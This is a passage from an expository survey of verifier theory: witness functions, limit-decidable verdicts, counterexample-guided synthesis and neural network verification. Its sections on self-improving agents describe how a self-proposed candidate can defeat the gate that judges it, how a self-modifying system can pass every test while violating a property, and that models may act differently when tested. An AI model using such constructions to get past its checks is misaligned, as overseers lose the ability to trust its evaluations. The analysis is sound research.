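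Ding and Zhang's other example is a solver that checks whether certain equations between strings of text are valid. Here the witness is a formula instead of a program. The construction still works because such formulas can encode the run of any program.

### Three rounds of correction

Correcting a verifier's error produces a new program, and the witness function applies to that program too, so the process can be repeated. A simple example starts with the cautious verifier from the toy example, here called V₀. The property is "never sends a file to an outside address", and V₀ accepts a program only if its text contains no instruction that opens a file or a network connection. Like M′ in Melo and colleagues' argument, each witness below runs the verifier on its own text and then behaves so as to make the verdict wrong, which avoids going through the halting problem.

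The first round uses a program D₀ that runs V₀ on its own text. If V₀ accepts, D₀ sends a file to an outside address, and otherwise it prints the time. Since the text of D₀ includes an instruction for sending the file, V₀ returns "unknown". D₀ therefore prints the time and never sends anything, so it has the property. Adding a line to V₀ that accepts the exact text of D₀ corrects the error and gives V₁.

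The second round uses D₁, the same program with V₁ in place of V₀. The exception in V₁ does not apply to D₁, because the texts of the two programs differ. V₁ therefore applies the old rule and returns "unknown", and D₁ prints the time. Adding D₁ to the exceptions gives V₂.

The third round produces D₂, which contains V₂ and also prints the time. The corrected verifier V₃ accepts D₀, D₁ and D₂ in addition to everything V₀ accepted.

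Each of these programs is also an error of the original verifier, V₀, because the later verifiers differ from V₀ only on programs already corrected. Ding and Zhang prove that the loop works for every witnessable problem and produces an endless list of different errors of V₀. If a verifier wrongly accepts a witness, the correction removes that witness from the accepted set instead of adding one.

If each verifier stores its exceptions in full, its length roughly doubles every round, because the new exception contains a copy of the whole previous verifier. After thirty rounds the verifier would be about a billion times as long as V₀. A programmer can avoid this by having the verifier recompute the earlier witnesses instead of storing them.

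### Why this does not contradict undecidability

A witness function produces a program on which the verifier fails, whereas a user wants a verdict on a program that someone else has chosen. The function that produced D₀ doesn't help a user find out whether V₀ is wrong about Backup, which copies a file to another folder. Fox gives a parallel from complexity theory, where researchers have shown that many particular problems are NP-complete. Rice's theorem nevertheless rules out a procedure that recognises every program that solves such a problem.

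V₀ also could not have applied the construction to itself. Finding the correct verdict on D₀ requires running V₀ on D₀ and reversing the answer. If V₀'s own check included this step, V₀ would need its own result on D₀ before it could produce one, so it would never finish. V₁ can include the correction because it is a different program, but it has the same problem with D₁.

Ding and Zhang's loop settles only the programs it has built itself. An engineer deciding whether to install Backup needs either a finer model of Backup, as in counterexample-guided refinement, or a better general rule in the verifier.

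### How much better the corrected verifier is

V₁ is better than V₀ because it makes the same errors except one. If V₀ is sound, so is V₁, because the loop only adds programs that have the property. But the imprecision of V₀ is infinite, so removing any finite number of programs from it leaves infinitely many.

The programs that the loop corrects are also of little interest. D₀, D₁ and D₂ only print the time, so they behave exactly like Clock, which V₀ accepted from the start. If a programmer adds a blank line to D₀, V₃ returns "unknown" for the new version, because the exception matches only the original text.

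This sensitivity to wording extends beyond lists of exceptions. By Rice's theorem, a verifier that always terminates and always gives equivalent programs the same verdict must accept either every program or none. Every useful verifier that always terminates therefore gives different verdicts on some equivalent programs. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, study this for abstract interpretation, a family of analyses that replace exact values with descriptions such as "positive" or "between 3 and 10". They show that the programs such an analysis handles imprecisely form a Turing-complete class, meaning that they can express any computation. They connect this with obfuscation, the practice of rewriting code to make it hard to analyse. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes the same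 weakness in practice, where some methods succeed or fail because of details of a program that seem inconsequential.

The loop can also miss some errors forever. V₀ wrongly refuses Backup, but the loop above never finds this error because every witness it produces prints the time. A different choice of witnesses might include Backup, but for this property no choice can catch every error of a sound verifier. If some choice did, a computer could list every harmless program by combining the programs that the verifier accepts with those that the loop finds. Together with a search for inputs that make a program send a file, this list would give an exact verifier, just as a list of proofs of harmlessness would, which is impossible. The loop must in fact miss infinitely many errors, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those programs to the list by hand.

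*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves a similar limit for abstract interpretation. For a fixed set of inputs and any non-trivial abstraction, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which the abstraction loses no information. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can list exactly the remaining programs either. However, an algorithm can list some programs from the first group, including at least one for each behaviour found in that group. This suggests that a developer could also rewrite a program into an equivalent one that the analysis handles precisely, instead of changing the analysis.

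A general rule can correct infinitely many errors at once. For example, D₀, D₁ and D₂ each run some verifier U on their own text, send a file if U accepts, and print the time otherwise. A new verifier V* could recognise this template, run U on the program for up to a million steps, and accept the program if U finishes without accepting it. V* is still sound, and it accepts all three programs, their successors until the verifiers inside them become too slow, and similar programs built from other verifiers. But V* has a witness of its own, the program D* in which U is V* itself. To judge D*, V* would have to simulate its own entire run on D*, including the simulation. It reaches the step limit and returns "unknown", so D* prints the time.

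Ding and Zhang allow any method of improvement in each round, so a rule like V* fits within their loop. But their theorem does not supply the rule, which someone had to find by noticing the template. Ding and Zhang conclude that their result "formally demonstrates that research efforts on such approximations are promising". This is stronger than what they prove, because adding a single line to a list of exceptions is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem guarantees that some improvement is always available, but not that it will help with any program people want to use.

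### Conditions of the theorem

The verifier must terminate on every program. The lenient verifier from the toy example, which runs each program once and watches for a file leaving the machine, can fail to terminate. If a program runs the lenient verifier on its own text, the verifier runs the program, which runs the verifier again, without end. Ding and Zhang address this by returning "unknown" when a tool exceeds a resource limit.

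Suppose the lenient verifier instead stops after a million steps and accepts the program if no file has left by then. When it runs its own witness, the witness is still running its copy of the verifier at the millionth step, so no file has left and the verifier accepts. Outside the test, the witness's copy of the verifier finishes and accepts, so the witness sends the file. The limit should count steps, not seconds, because otherwise the verdict could change with the speed of the machine and the witness might no longer be an error.

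The verifier's code must also be fixed and known. A witness function does not apply to a panel of human reviewers, or to a commercial service whose code is secret. If the developers update the verifier, the new version may not err on a witness against the old one. But the verifier can use any method, including a trained network, provided that it always terminates and gives the same text the same verdict. A language model that judges other systems would qualify if it met those conditions and someone had its weights and code.

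Finally, the objects that the verifier judges must be expressive enough to carry out any computation, including a run of the verifier, but they need not look like programs. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) comes with a short C program that takes a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and searches for natural numbers that make it zero. Given x² + 1, which is never zero, it runs forever. No analyser can correctly determine for every polynomial whether the search halts, because a well-known theorem shows that the existence of solutions is undecidable. The proof presents a family of inputs on which every analyser fails at least once, but it does not identify the polynomial on which a particular analyser fails. Ding and Zhang's theorem on reductions implies that an algorithm can turn the code of any such analyser into a polynomial that the analyser gets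 wrong, because the halting problem reduces to the existence of solutions.

### Which learned systems meet the conditions

A property of a fixed-size network with finitely many possible inputs is decidable, because a verifier could in principle try every input. For images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, that would take about 10^1888 runs, which nobody could carry out. There can still be no witness function for such a property, because an exact verifier has no errors to find. When verifiers fail on these networks, the cause is a shortage of time or memory or an imprecise method, not undecidability.

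An agent that can loop and store notes without limit may meet the conditions. Suppose a verifier is meant to judge any agent built from one particular language model and whatever control code a developer writes around it. If the control code can express any computation, the witness function applies, but it can return an agent whose control code contains the verifier and never calls the model. The verifier would really be wrong about this agent, but the error would reveal nothing about the model or its training. If the control code is fixed too, and the agent runs any program a user requests, the verifier has to judge the agent and the request together, and the witness is a request.

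The result does not depend on unlimited running time if inputs can be arbitrarily long. The program t′ from the discussion of time limits always halts, but it does more computation on longer inputs, and the reduction that produces it carries the witness function over. A verifier for programs that always answer within the time limit and never output F therefore has computable errors too. If it wrongly accepts the witness built from t′, the witness outputs F only on inputs long enough for it to finish running the verifier. A language model with a fixed context window and no outside memory has a limited input length, so this argument does not apply to it.

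Real agents have finite memory and time, and the witness has to run the verifier before it can act. If a verifier takes a week in a data centre to check an agent that must respond within a minute on a laptop, the agent cannot run the verifier on its own text. This construction then fails, although there might still be a way to predict the verdict with less computation. The theorem is therefore most relevant to verifiers that are fast compared with the systems they judge.

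### A problem without a witness function

Some undecidable problems are not witnessable. Ding and Zhang first observe that a witnessable set P must contain an infinite set that an algorithm can list. This is because the loop can start with the verifier that accepts nothing. Every error of this verifier is a member of P, so the loop lists members of P without end.

They then construct a set X of natural numbers that contains no such list. For every infinite set that an algorithm can list and that leaves out infinitely many numbers, they remove one of its members from X. They never remove two neighbouring numbers, so infinitely many remain. X contains none of these listable sets, because it lacks at least one member of each. X is undecidable, so every verifier for it still makes infinitely many errors, but no single algorithm can find an error in every verifier.

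The classes of witnessable and non-witnessable problems are both as large as the set of real numbers. Ding and Zhang do not connect X to any practical task, and X cannot be a non-trivial behavioural property, since all of those are witnessable.

### Practical use

Ding and Zhang state that their constructions are meant to show what is possible in theory, not to be the most efficient way to find errors. The theorem concerns only computability, and they leave how much time and memory the process needs to future work. They also point out that the witness depends on how the verifier is written, so the construction may produce witnesses that behave differently for two verifiers that give identical verdicts on every program.

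In the doctoral thesis *Witness Functions in Program Analysis and Complexity Theory*, Ding (2024) relates the theorem to two working tools. One combines several approximate analyses of how data flows through a program, so that each can rule out possibilities the others would otherwise have to consider. This process eventually stops making progress, but the theorem implies that a more precise verifier still exists. The other tool infers what a piece of generic C++ code requires of the types it is used with. It processed more than 110,000 lines in under 1.5 seconds and inferred non-trivial requirements for 30% to 40% of the function templates. The performance of both tools comes from methods designed for their particular tasks. Ding lists running a witness function on them as future work, and also leaves open exactly which undecidable problems are witnessable.

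Ding suggests that witnesses could serve as test cases for analysers, because each has a known correct verdict, which is often hard to obtain in software testing. He expects the witnesses to be "typically large and involved", and proposes shrinking them with standard tools to get hints about what to improve. Such tools delete parts of a test case and check whether the error remains. This check is difficult for a witness, because the construction gives the correct verdict only for the original program, and no general procedure can give it for the shortened versions.

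## Proofs about where repeated correction leads

Ding and Zhang's loop can correct a verifier forever without reaching some of its errors. Other ways of improving a verifier eventually produce the right verdict on every program, although nobody can tell in general when this has happened. For some properties, no algorithm can eventually produce the right verdict on every program.

### Verdicts that settle in the limit

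In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each studied procedures that may change their answer. Such a trial-and-error procedure computes a verdict v(p, s) on a program p in finite time at each stage s = 0, 1, 2, .... The procedure decides a property in the limit if, for every program, the verdict eventually becomes correct and never changes again.

The property "never outputs F", where F is again a forbidden string, has a simple procedure of this kind. At stage s, the procedure runs p on the first s inputs for s steps each, and answers "safe" unless one of these runs has output F. If p never outputs F, the verdict is always "safe". If p outputs F on some input, the verdict changes to "unsafe" at the first stage that reaches such an output, and stays there. The verdict therefore changes at most once and is eventually right.

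However, a final "safe" verdict looks exactly like a provisional one, so a long run without a violation does not, in general, guarantee that none will follow. If an algorithm could compute, for every program, a stage by which the verdict is final, then running the procedure to that stage would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out. For the same reason, no computable formula based on a program's length can give an upper limit on the wait.

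Stopping the procedure at a fixed stage s gives an ordinary verifier V_s that always terminates. V_s is complete because it accepts every harmless program, but it is not sound because it also accepts programs that first output F after stage s. Raising s removes errors and never adds any. Every V_s still wrongly accepts infinitely many programs, but no program is wrongly accepted by every V_s. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers are above any given limit, but no number is above every limit.

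Wrongly accepting some programs along the way is unavoidable. If an algorithm could produce a sequence of sound verifiers for this property, and each harmless program was accepted by at least one of them, the algorithm could list all the harmless programs. The discussion of Ding and Zhang's loop showed that this is impossible. A developer can have verifiers that never accept a harmful program, or verifiers that are eventually right about every program, but no algorithm can produce a sequence that does both.

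Joseph Shoenfield's 1959 limit lemma shows that trial and error can decide exactly those properties that an ordinary program could decide if it could also use an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. To decide whether a program p never outputs F, it would need to use the device only once, to check whether a program that searches for an input on which p outputs F ever halts.

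### A property whose verdict never settles

"Always eventually answers", meaning that a program halts on every input, is not one of these properties. Given any trial-and-error procedure v for it, we can build a program R that runs v on R's own text. On input n, R computes v(R, n), v(R, n + 1), v(R, n + 2) and so on until v returns the verdict "does not always answer". R then prints "OK" and halts.

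If v settles on "always answers", then R searches forever without answering for every large enough n, so the verdict is wrong. If v settles on "does not always answer", then R finds such a verdict for every n and answers every input, so the verdict is again wrong. Otherwise, v keeps changing its verdict forever. Therefore, no procedure is eventually right about every program.

This also limits any automated way of improving verifiers. If an algorithm produces a sequence of verifiers, we can treat the answer of verifier s as the verdict at stage s, and the sequence will be wrong about its own version of R infinitely often. Ding and Zhang's theorem still applies to this property, so each verifier in the sequence can be more precise than the last without the sequence converging on the truth.

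Adding a deadline makes the problem easier. If the requirement is "answers every input within a million steps", a single run that exceeds the limit violates it. A verifier that calls the program safe until a violation turns up will then eventually be right, as it is for "never outputs F".

### Why violations are easier to establish than their absence

The Rice–Shapiro theorem explains these differences. It concerns behavioural properties that a procedure can confirm. Such a procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program with the property and never answers "yes" for any other program, though it may run forever on those. By the theorem, a program has such a property exactly when some finite table of its inputs and outputs has it, where a table counts as a program that gives the listed outputs and never answers any other input.

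A table with one row is enough to show that a program outputs F. The empty table, which stands for a program that never answers, has the property "never outputs F", and it is part of every program's behaviour. So no procedure can confirm this property for every harmless program, because if one could, every program would have the property, including those that output F.

No general procedure can confirm that a program always eventually answers, or that it sometimes fails to. If a procedure can confirm a property of programs' input-output behaviour, a program has that property exactly when some finite part of its input-output table has it. No finite table answers every input, so if a procedure could confirm that a program always answers, no program would always answer. The empty table is part of every program's table and leaves inputs unanswered, so if a procedure could confirm that a program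 sometimes fails to answer, every program would sometimes fail.

As with Rice's theorem, it is still possible to prove particular programs harmless. The cautious verifier correctly accepts Clock by analysing its text, and no finite number of test runs would have justified accepting it.

Behavioural properties can be undecidable even when every program is known to halt. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem implies that if a behavioural property of such programs is decidable, then finitely many of each program's outputs are enough to settle whether it has the property. "Always returns an even number" is therefore undecidable, since a program can return even numbers on any finite set of inputs and still return an odd number on another.

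### Proposing and checking candidates

Counterexamples can also correct the program instead of the verifier. Armando Solar-Lezama and his colleagues developed a method that does this, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs automatically. The programmer supplies a specification and a sketch, which is a program with gaps. A proposer fills the gaps so that the program is correct on all examples collected so far. A checker then looks for an input on which this candidate violates the specification. If the checker finds one, it adds the input to the examples and the proposer tries again; otherwise the loop stops.

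For instance, suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers a and b. The sketch is "if a ? b, return a; otherwise return b", and the gap can hold <, ≤, >, ≥, = or ≠. The proposer starts with <. The checker finds that this candidate returns 1 for a = 1 and b = 2, and ≤ and ≠ are ruled out too because they fail on the same input. The proposer then tries =, and the checker finds that it returns 1 for a = 2 and b = 1. Only > and ≥ remain, and both are correct, so the next proposal succeeds.

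With finitely many candidates, the loop always ends if each check does, because every counterexample rules out at least the current candidate and the proposer never returns to a ruled-out one. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) also shows that the number of counterexamples needed in the worst case is at least the teaching dimension of the candidate set, which is the smallest number of examples with which a teacher could single out any program in it. The paper proves as well that the problem is NP-hard for a large class of such methods, so the loop may take far too long to end.

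Jha and Seshia note that the checker does not have to prove a candidate correct. In some versions of the method, it only searches for counterexamples. When such a loop stops, the search has found no counterexample to the candidate, but the candidate may still violate the specification on an input the checker missed.

### Which counterexamples help

With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never stop. Jha and Seshia model this case with sets of whole numbers, where each number stands for a possible behaviour. The target is the set of acceptable behaviours, and a counterexample is a number in the candidate but not in the target. The proposer also receives a stream of correct examples that eventually includes every member of the target. It succeeds if it settles on the target after finitely many rounds. As with trial-and-error verdicts, it does not need a way to detect that it has succeeded.

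*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) had already shown that a checker that always returns the smallest counterexample does not enable the proposer to identify any more families of targets than one that may return any counterexample, although programmers often find small counterexamples easier to understand. This is because the proposer can find the smallest one itself. If the checker returns 50, the proposer can ask about each smaller member of the candidate separately, as a set containing only that number.

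A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples reduces what the loop can learn. Jha and Seshia's proof uses targets of the form "all numbers greater than i", but this example fails in their own model because the smallest correct example already reveals i. The result does hold for another family, which contains the set of all whole numbers and, for each odd i, the set of all even numbers plus the odd numbers up to i.

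With an unrestricted checker, the proposer can first guess the set of all whole numbers. If the checker finds no counterexample, that guess is correct. Otherwise the target's odd numbers stop somewhere, and the proposer can always guess that they stop at the largest one it has seen, which will eventually be true. Now suppose that the checker only reports counterexamples below 1,000, and that the target's odd numbers either stop beyond 1,000 or never stop. The checker never reports anything, so the proposer must rely on the correct examples alone. These can arrive in an order where each new odd number appears only after the proposer guesses that the last one was the limit, and this can repeat forever. The target is then the set of all whole numbers, but the proposer never settles on it.

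A test suite that only tries inputs up to a fixed length has the same problem. More rounds of testing and repair cannot correct an error that appears only on longer inputs, unless something other than the tests reveals it.

Jha and Seshia also consider counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, because engineers often simulate a design only for as long as its known good runs last. They claim that, for a proposer with limited memory, this restriction makes some families of targets identifiable and others unidentifiable. It might help because the proposer can learn from the checker's answers how large the forgotten examples were.

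Their paper does not convincingly prove either half of this claim. To show that the restriction can hurt, they use targets of the form {0, 1, …, i}, but the proposer could identify i from the largest correct example. To show that it can help, they argue that a proposer with an unrestricted checker cannot distinguish two targets that differ by a single number. However, the proposer could distinguish them by asking the checker about that number alone, as their other proofs allow. The effect of a fixed limit is better established.

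### Candidates that react to the checker

These models assume that a candidate's behaviour does not depend on the checker's verdict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers an AI agent that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that accepts or rejects each change. The gate V(p, q) must always terminate with a verdict on whether to replace the current program p with a candidate q. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

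Moser and colleagues' simplest score gives a program 1 point if it outputs 1 on input 0, and no points otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate, V(p, q), and outputs 0 if the gate accepts q as an improvement on p and 1 if the gate rejects it. Then q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so no gate can be both sound and complete. The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

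Their second theorem shows that finding an improvement is no easier than judging one. The gate receives the code of a program that lists proposals, and only has to pick one improvement if the list contains any. In the proof, the list consists of a proposal q followed by endless copies of p, and q outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, it has picked a program no better than p, and if it picks p or picks nothing, it has missed an improvement.

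Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. If it terminates on every sequence of flips, it can use only finitely many sequences for each pair. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

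Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from building q, but a candidate that defeats the gate still exists. Moser and colleagues add that a proposer may learn to predict a hidden gate from its past verdicts. Some language models behave differently when tested. But q needs the gate's exact verdict on q itself, so an imperfect prediction would not guarantee an error by the gate. A gate that uses a person's judgment falls outside the theorems because it is not an algorithm.

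A gate could also accept a change only after a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements under their simple score. The Rice–Shapiro theorem suggests that this is because a single run can show that the new program succeeds, but a proof of improvement must also show that the old program never does.

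### Guarantees for a bounded score

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate has to check. Their bounded score gives a program 1 point only if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps. The gate considers a limited number of candidates, allows a limited time to generate each one, and runs each for up to T steps. It then returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. The procedure always terminates, returns only programs that raise the bounded score, and finds an improvement whenever the candidates within budget include one.

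The self-referential candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole gate before answering, and the gate runs candidates for up to T steps, so the candidate would exceed its own limit and score nothing. The limits can vary with the program, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts. The result also extends to agents that interact with an environment if there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation in each round, and probabilities and rewards that the gate can calculate exactly as fractions.

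These guarantees cover the bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program has six tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks it solves on time, and the true score also counts those it solves late. Each update below makes one late answer arrive on time and turns another into a failure.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
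| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. None of the programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. The chain is an invented example, so it does not show that training often has this effect. If late answers are useless to the user, the bounded score may be the better measure.

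The possible damage is also limited. Every task solved in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never fall below the bounded score, and a program that solves all six tasks in time has a perfect true score. This holds only because the bounded score never counts a failure as a success. If a reward model gives points for wrong answers, the true score can fall below the model's score.

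Moser and colleagues recommend rechecking periodically with a larger time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. If the limit keeps growing, the comparison between any two fixed programs becomes a trial-and-error verdict. Each program's bounded score can rise at most once per task, so the comparison eventually settles on the truth. But in the meantime the agent may have acted on a bad update, and later updates may build on it.

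The first three theorems, on judging, searching and bounded scores, come with a formalisation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to Moser and colleagues, the formalisation leaves out the results on randomised gates and falling true scores, although both have short proofs.

### Systems that change ahead of the tests

Trial and error is reliable only if the system stays the same while the tests become more thorough. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a system that modifies itself between tests. The paper is a June 2026 preprint on Zenodo, which does not peer-review submissions.

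At each stage t, the verifier in this preprint observes the system's behaviour on a finite window of inputs O(t). An algorithm fixes the windows in advance, and the verdict depends only on behaviour inside them. The verifier is "faithful", meaning it accepts whenever everything in the window is acceptable. Gumbau Mezquita claims that for every such verifier, some self-modifying system can satisfy it forever while violating the property being verified at every stage.

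The construction uses the property "answers every input with OK". At stage t, the system answers "OK" to every input in the window O(t) and gives some other answer to all the rest. If the windows grow until they cover every input, any version left unchanged would eventually fail. The system keeps passing because it replaces each version before the tests reach an input which that version gets wrong. If the window never changes, the system does not need to modify itself.

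This argument depends on the verifier seeing only outputs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every verifier that finishes must have this limit, because it cannot inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can read the program's text, as the cautious verifier does, and the text of these systems would show that they treat the test inputs differently. The argument also does not cover inputs chosen at random after the system is fixed. The systems in the proof misbehave on every input outside the window, so testing one such input would expose them. Random tests could easily miss a system like Sleeper, however, because it misbehaves on only one input.

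The proof has two further gaps. It assumes that, whatever the window, the system can violate the property outside it, but the theorem does not state this assumption. The assumption fails if the property concerns only the answer to one input and the window contains that input. The preprint also requires that two programs with the same behaviour still behave alike after an update, but the proof does not establish this. For example, if the windows at stages 0 and 1 are the same but the window at stage 2 is different, versions 0 and 1 behave identically while their successors do not. Dropping this requirement would not affect the main point, because the list of systems that pass each test does not depend on it.

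Another theorem in the preprint applies Rice's theorem to updates. For certain update rules that preserve a property in some programs and destroy it in others, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next update will preserve the property. This does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, because engineers can choose an update rule that always preserves the property. For example, updates could replace the whole model but never alter or bypass an output filter that blocks F, like the one Melo and colleagues suggest.

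## Experiments with formal verifiers of trained networks

Tools that verify neural networks usually check one network, with fixed weights, on a limited range of inputs. Whether such a network has a given property is usually decidable, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Refinement has greatly reduced that amount for some small networks, but the largest networks in these experiments are far smaller than current language models.

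### On and off units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then find the largest output possible with that pattern of units.

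An exact verifier could simply go through all the patterns. This works even though the region contains infinitely many inputs, because the number of patterns is finite. However, n units can have up to 2^n patterns, so each extra unit can double the work. A network with 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, has up to 2 × 10^90. (Transformers also use functions built from exponentials, which have no linear pieces, so verifiers need other methods for them.)

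Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a network violates a property on some input is NP-complete, even for simple networks and properties. Finding such an input can be very hard, although confirming the violation is then easy. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, cite the 2017 result to explain why network size limits verification so severely.

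The reason is that ReLUs can encode logical puzzles. Suppose a puzzle asks which of the statements A, B, C and so on are true, given conditions such as "A or B or not C". We can build a network with one input for each statement, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true, whose output is a sum of penalties:

- For the condition "A or B or not C", the penalty is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the condition is met and 1 when it is not.
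- For each input a, the penalty is a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

No penalty is negative, so the output reaches 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for the property "the output is always above 0" would therefore be a fast solver for every puzzle of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

### Transformers that read text of any length

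The puzzle network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can read texts of different lengths. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers that accept or reject texts of any length. They prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, here the transformer. They write that, under standard assumptions, the running time is then doubly exponential. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

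The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses transformers that can count very high. For example, a transformer can accept only texts made of numbered blocks, 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, where each block also contains a letter that has to fit the letter in the next block. They show that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can check such a sequence for numbers up to 2^(2^N), which is more than 10^308 for N = 10. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be so long that no test would reach it.

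The problem is still decidable, unlike the same question about an agent that runs in a loop with unlimited memory. Any transformer of this kind can be translated into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, though the automaton may be doubly exponentially larger.

Deployed language models differ from the transformers in this proof in two ways. They have a limited context window, so they never read a text of 10^308 symbols. They also blend information from many positions, whereas the proof assumes "unique-hard" attention, in which each head looks only at the position with the highest score. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification as a stepping-stone, partly because researchers have often observed real transformers focusing on very few positions. Like NP-completeness, the hardness result concerns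 the worst case and does not show that a typical trained transformer is this hard to verify.

### Interval bounds and splitting

Verifiers avoid going through every pattern by computing bounds on the output. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Interval analysis pushes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the property.

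The apparent violation, y = 2, is spurious. It requires both ReLUs to output 1, so x would have to be both 1 and −1. The analysis allows this because it does not record that the two units depend on the same x.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so y is at most 1 for every input, which proves the property.

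Many current tools use linear bounds, which do record the connection with x. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the example, this gives upper bounds of (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. These add up to 1 for every x, so linear bounds prove the property without splitting.

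Linear bounds also fail on larger networks, because each unit that might be on or off adds some error. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one with such a unit on and one with it off, so that the unit adds no error in either case. The verifier is finished with a case once the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it again. This method, called branch and bound, still checks all 2^n patterns in the worst case, but it can often stop much earlier.

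### Merging neurons

Elboher and colleagues adapt Clarke and colleagues' counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to neural networks. They merge neurons to get a smaller network to check, much as the traffic light example merged the green and yellow states into "go".

The smaller network must never give a lower output than the original, so that if its output stays below some limit c, the original's does too. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that has two neurons and one input x between 20 and 21. The first neuron multiplies x by 10 and the second by 1, and the output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, which makes 34x. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 800, which is true because the largest output is 34 × 21 = 714.

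The method merges the two neurons into one with the larger of their incoming weights, 10, and the sum of their outgoing weights, 3 + 4 = 7. The merged network outputs 70x, which is never less than the original network's 34x for these inputs. A verifier finds that the merged network outputs 1,400 for x = 20, which is over the limit. The original network outputs only 680 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits the merged neuron. In this case the split restores the original network, and the verifier proves the property.

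Taking the larger weight is only safe if raising a neuron's value always raises the output. Many neurons raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. Elboher and colleagues therefore replace each neuron with up to four copies. The copies receive the same inputs but divide the outgoing connections between them, so each copy affects the output in only one direction. The replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The method can then merge copies of the same type in the same layer, taking the smaller incoming weight for types that lower the output.

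The rest of the loop is the same as for the traffic light. An ordinary verifier checks the smaller network, the method tests any counterexample on the original network, and if the counterexample is spurious, the method makes another split. Each split separates out the original neuron whose value and incoming weights differ most from those of the merged neuron that replaced it.

The loop must end because all the merging happens at the start, and every later round undoes some of it. A network with 300 hidden neurons has at most 1,200 after copying, so fewer than 1,200 splits restore the original behaviour exactly, after which no counterexample can be spurious. This guarantee depends on the ordinary verifier always finishing. Ding and Zhang's loop can go on forever.

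The loop is guaranteed to end, but Cohen and colleagues point out that many rounds of splitting can take longer than checking the original network directly. They tighten the property as well as the network. In the example, the merged network's output is always at least 686 higher than the original's, so it is enough to prove that the merged output never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its maximum is 70 × 21 = 1,470, so no split is necessary. However, the figure of 686 comes from the original network's maximum of 714, which already proves the property. The idea is useful on larger networks only if the difference can be bounded with less computation. Cohen and colleagues report that their tool verified significantly more problems within the time limit and needed far fewer refinement steps.

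### What merging achieved

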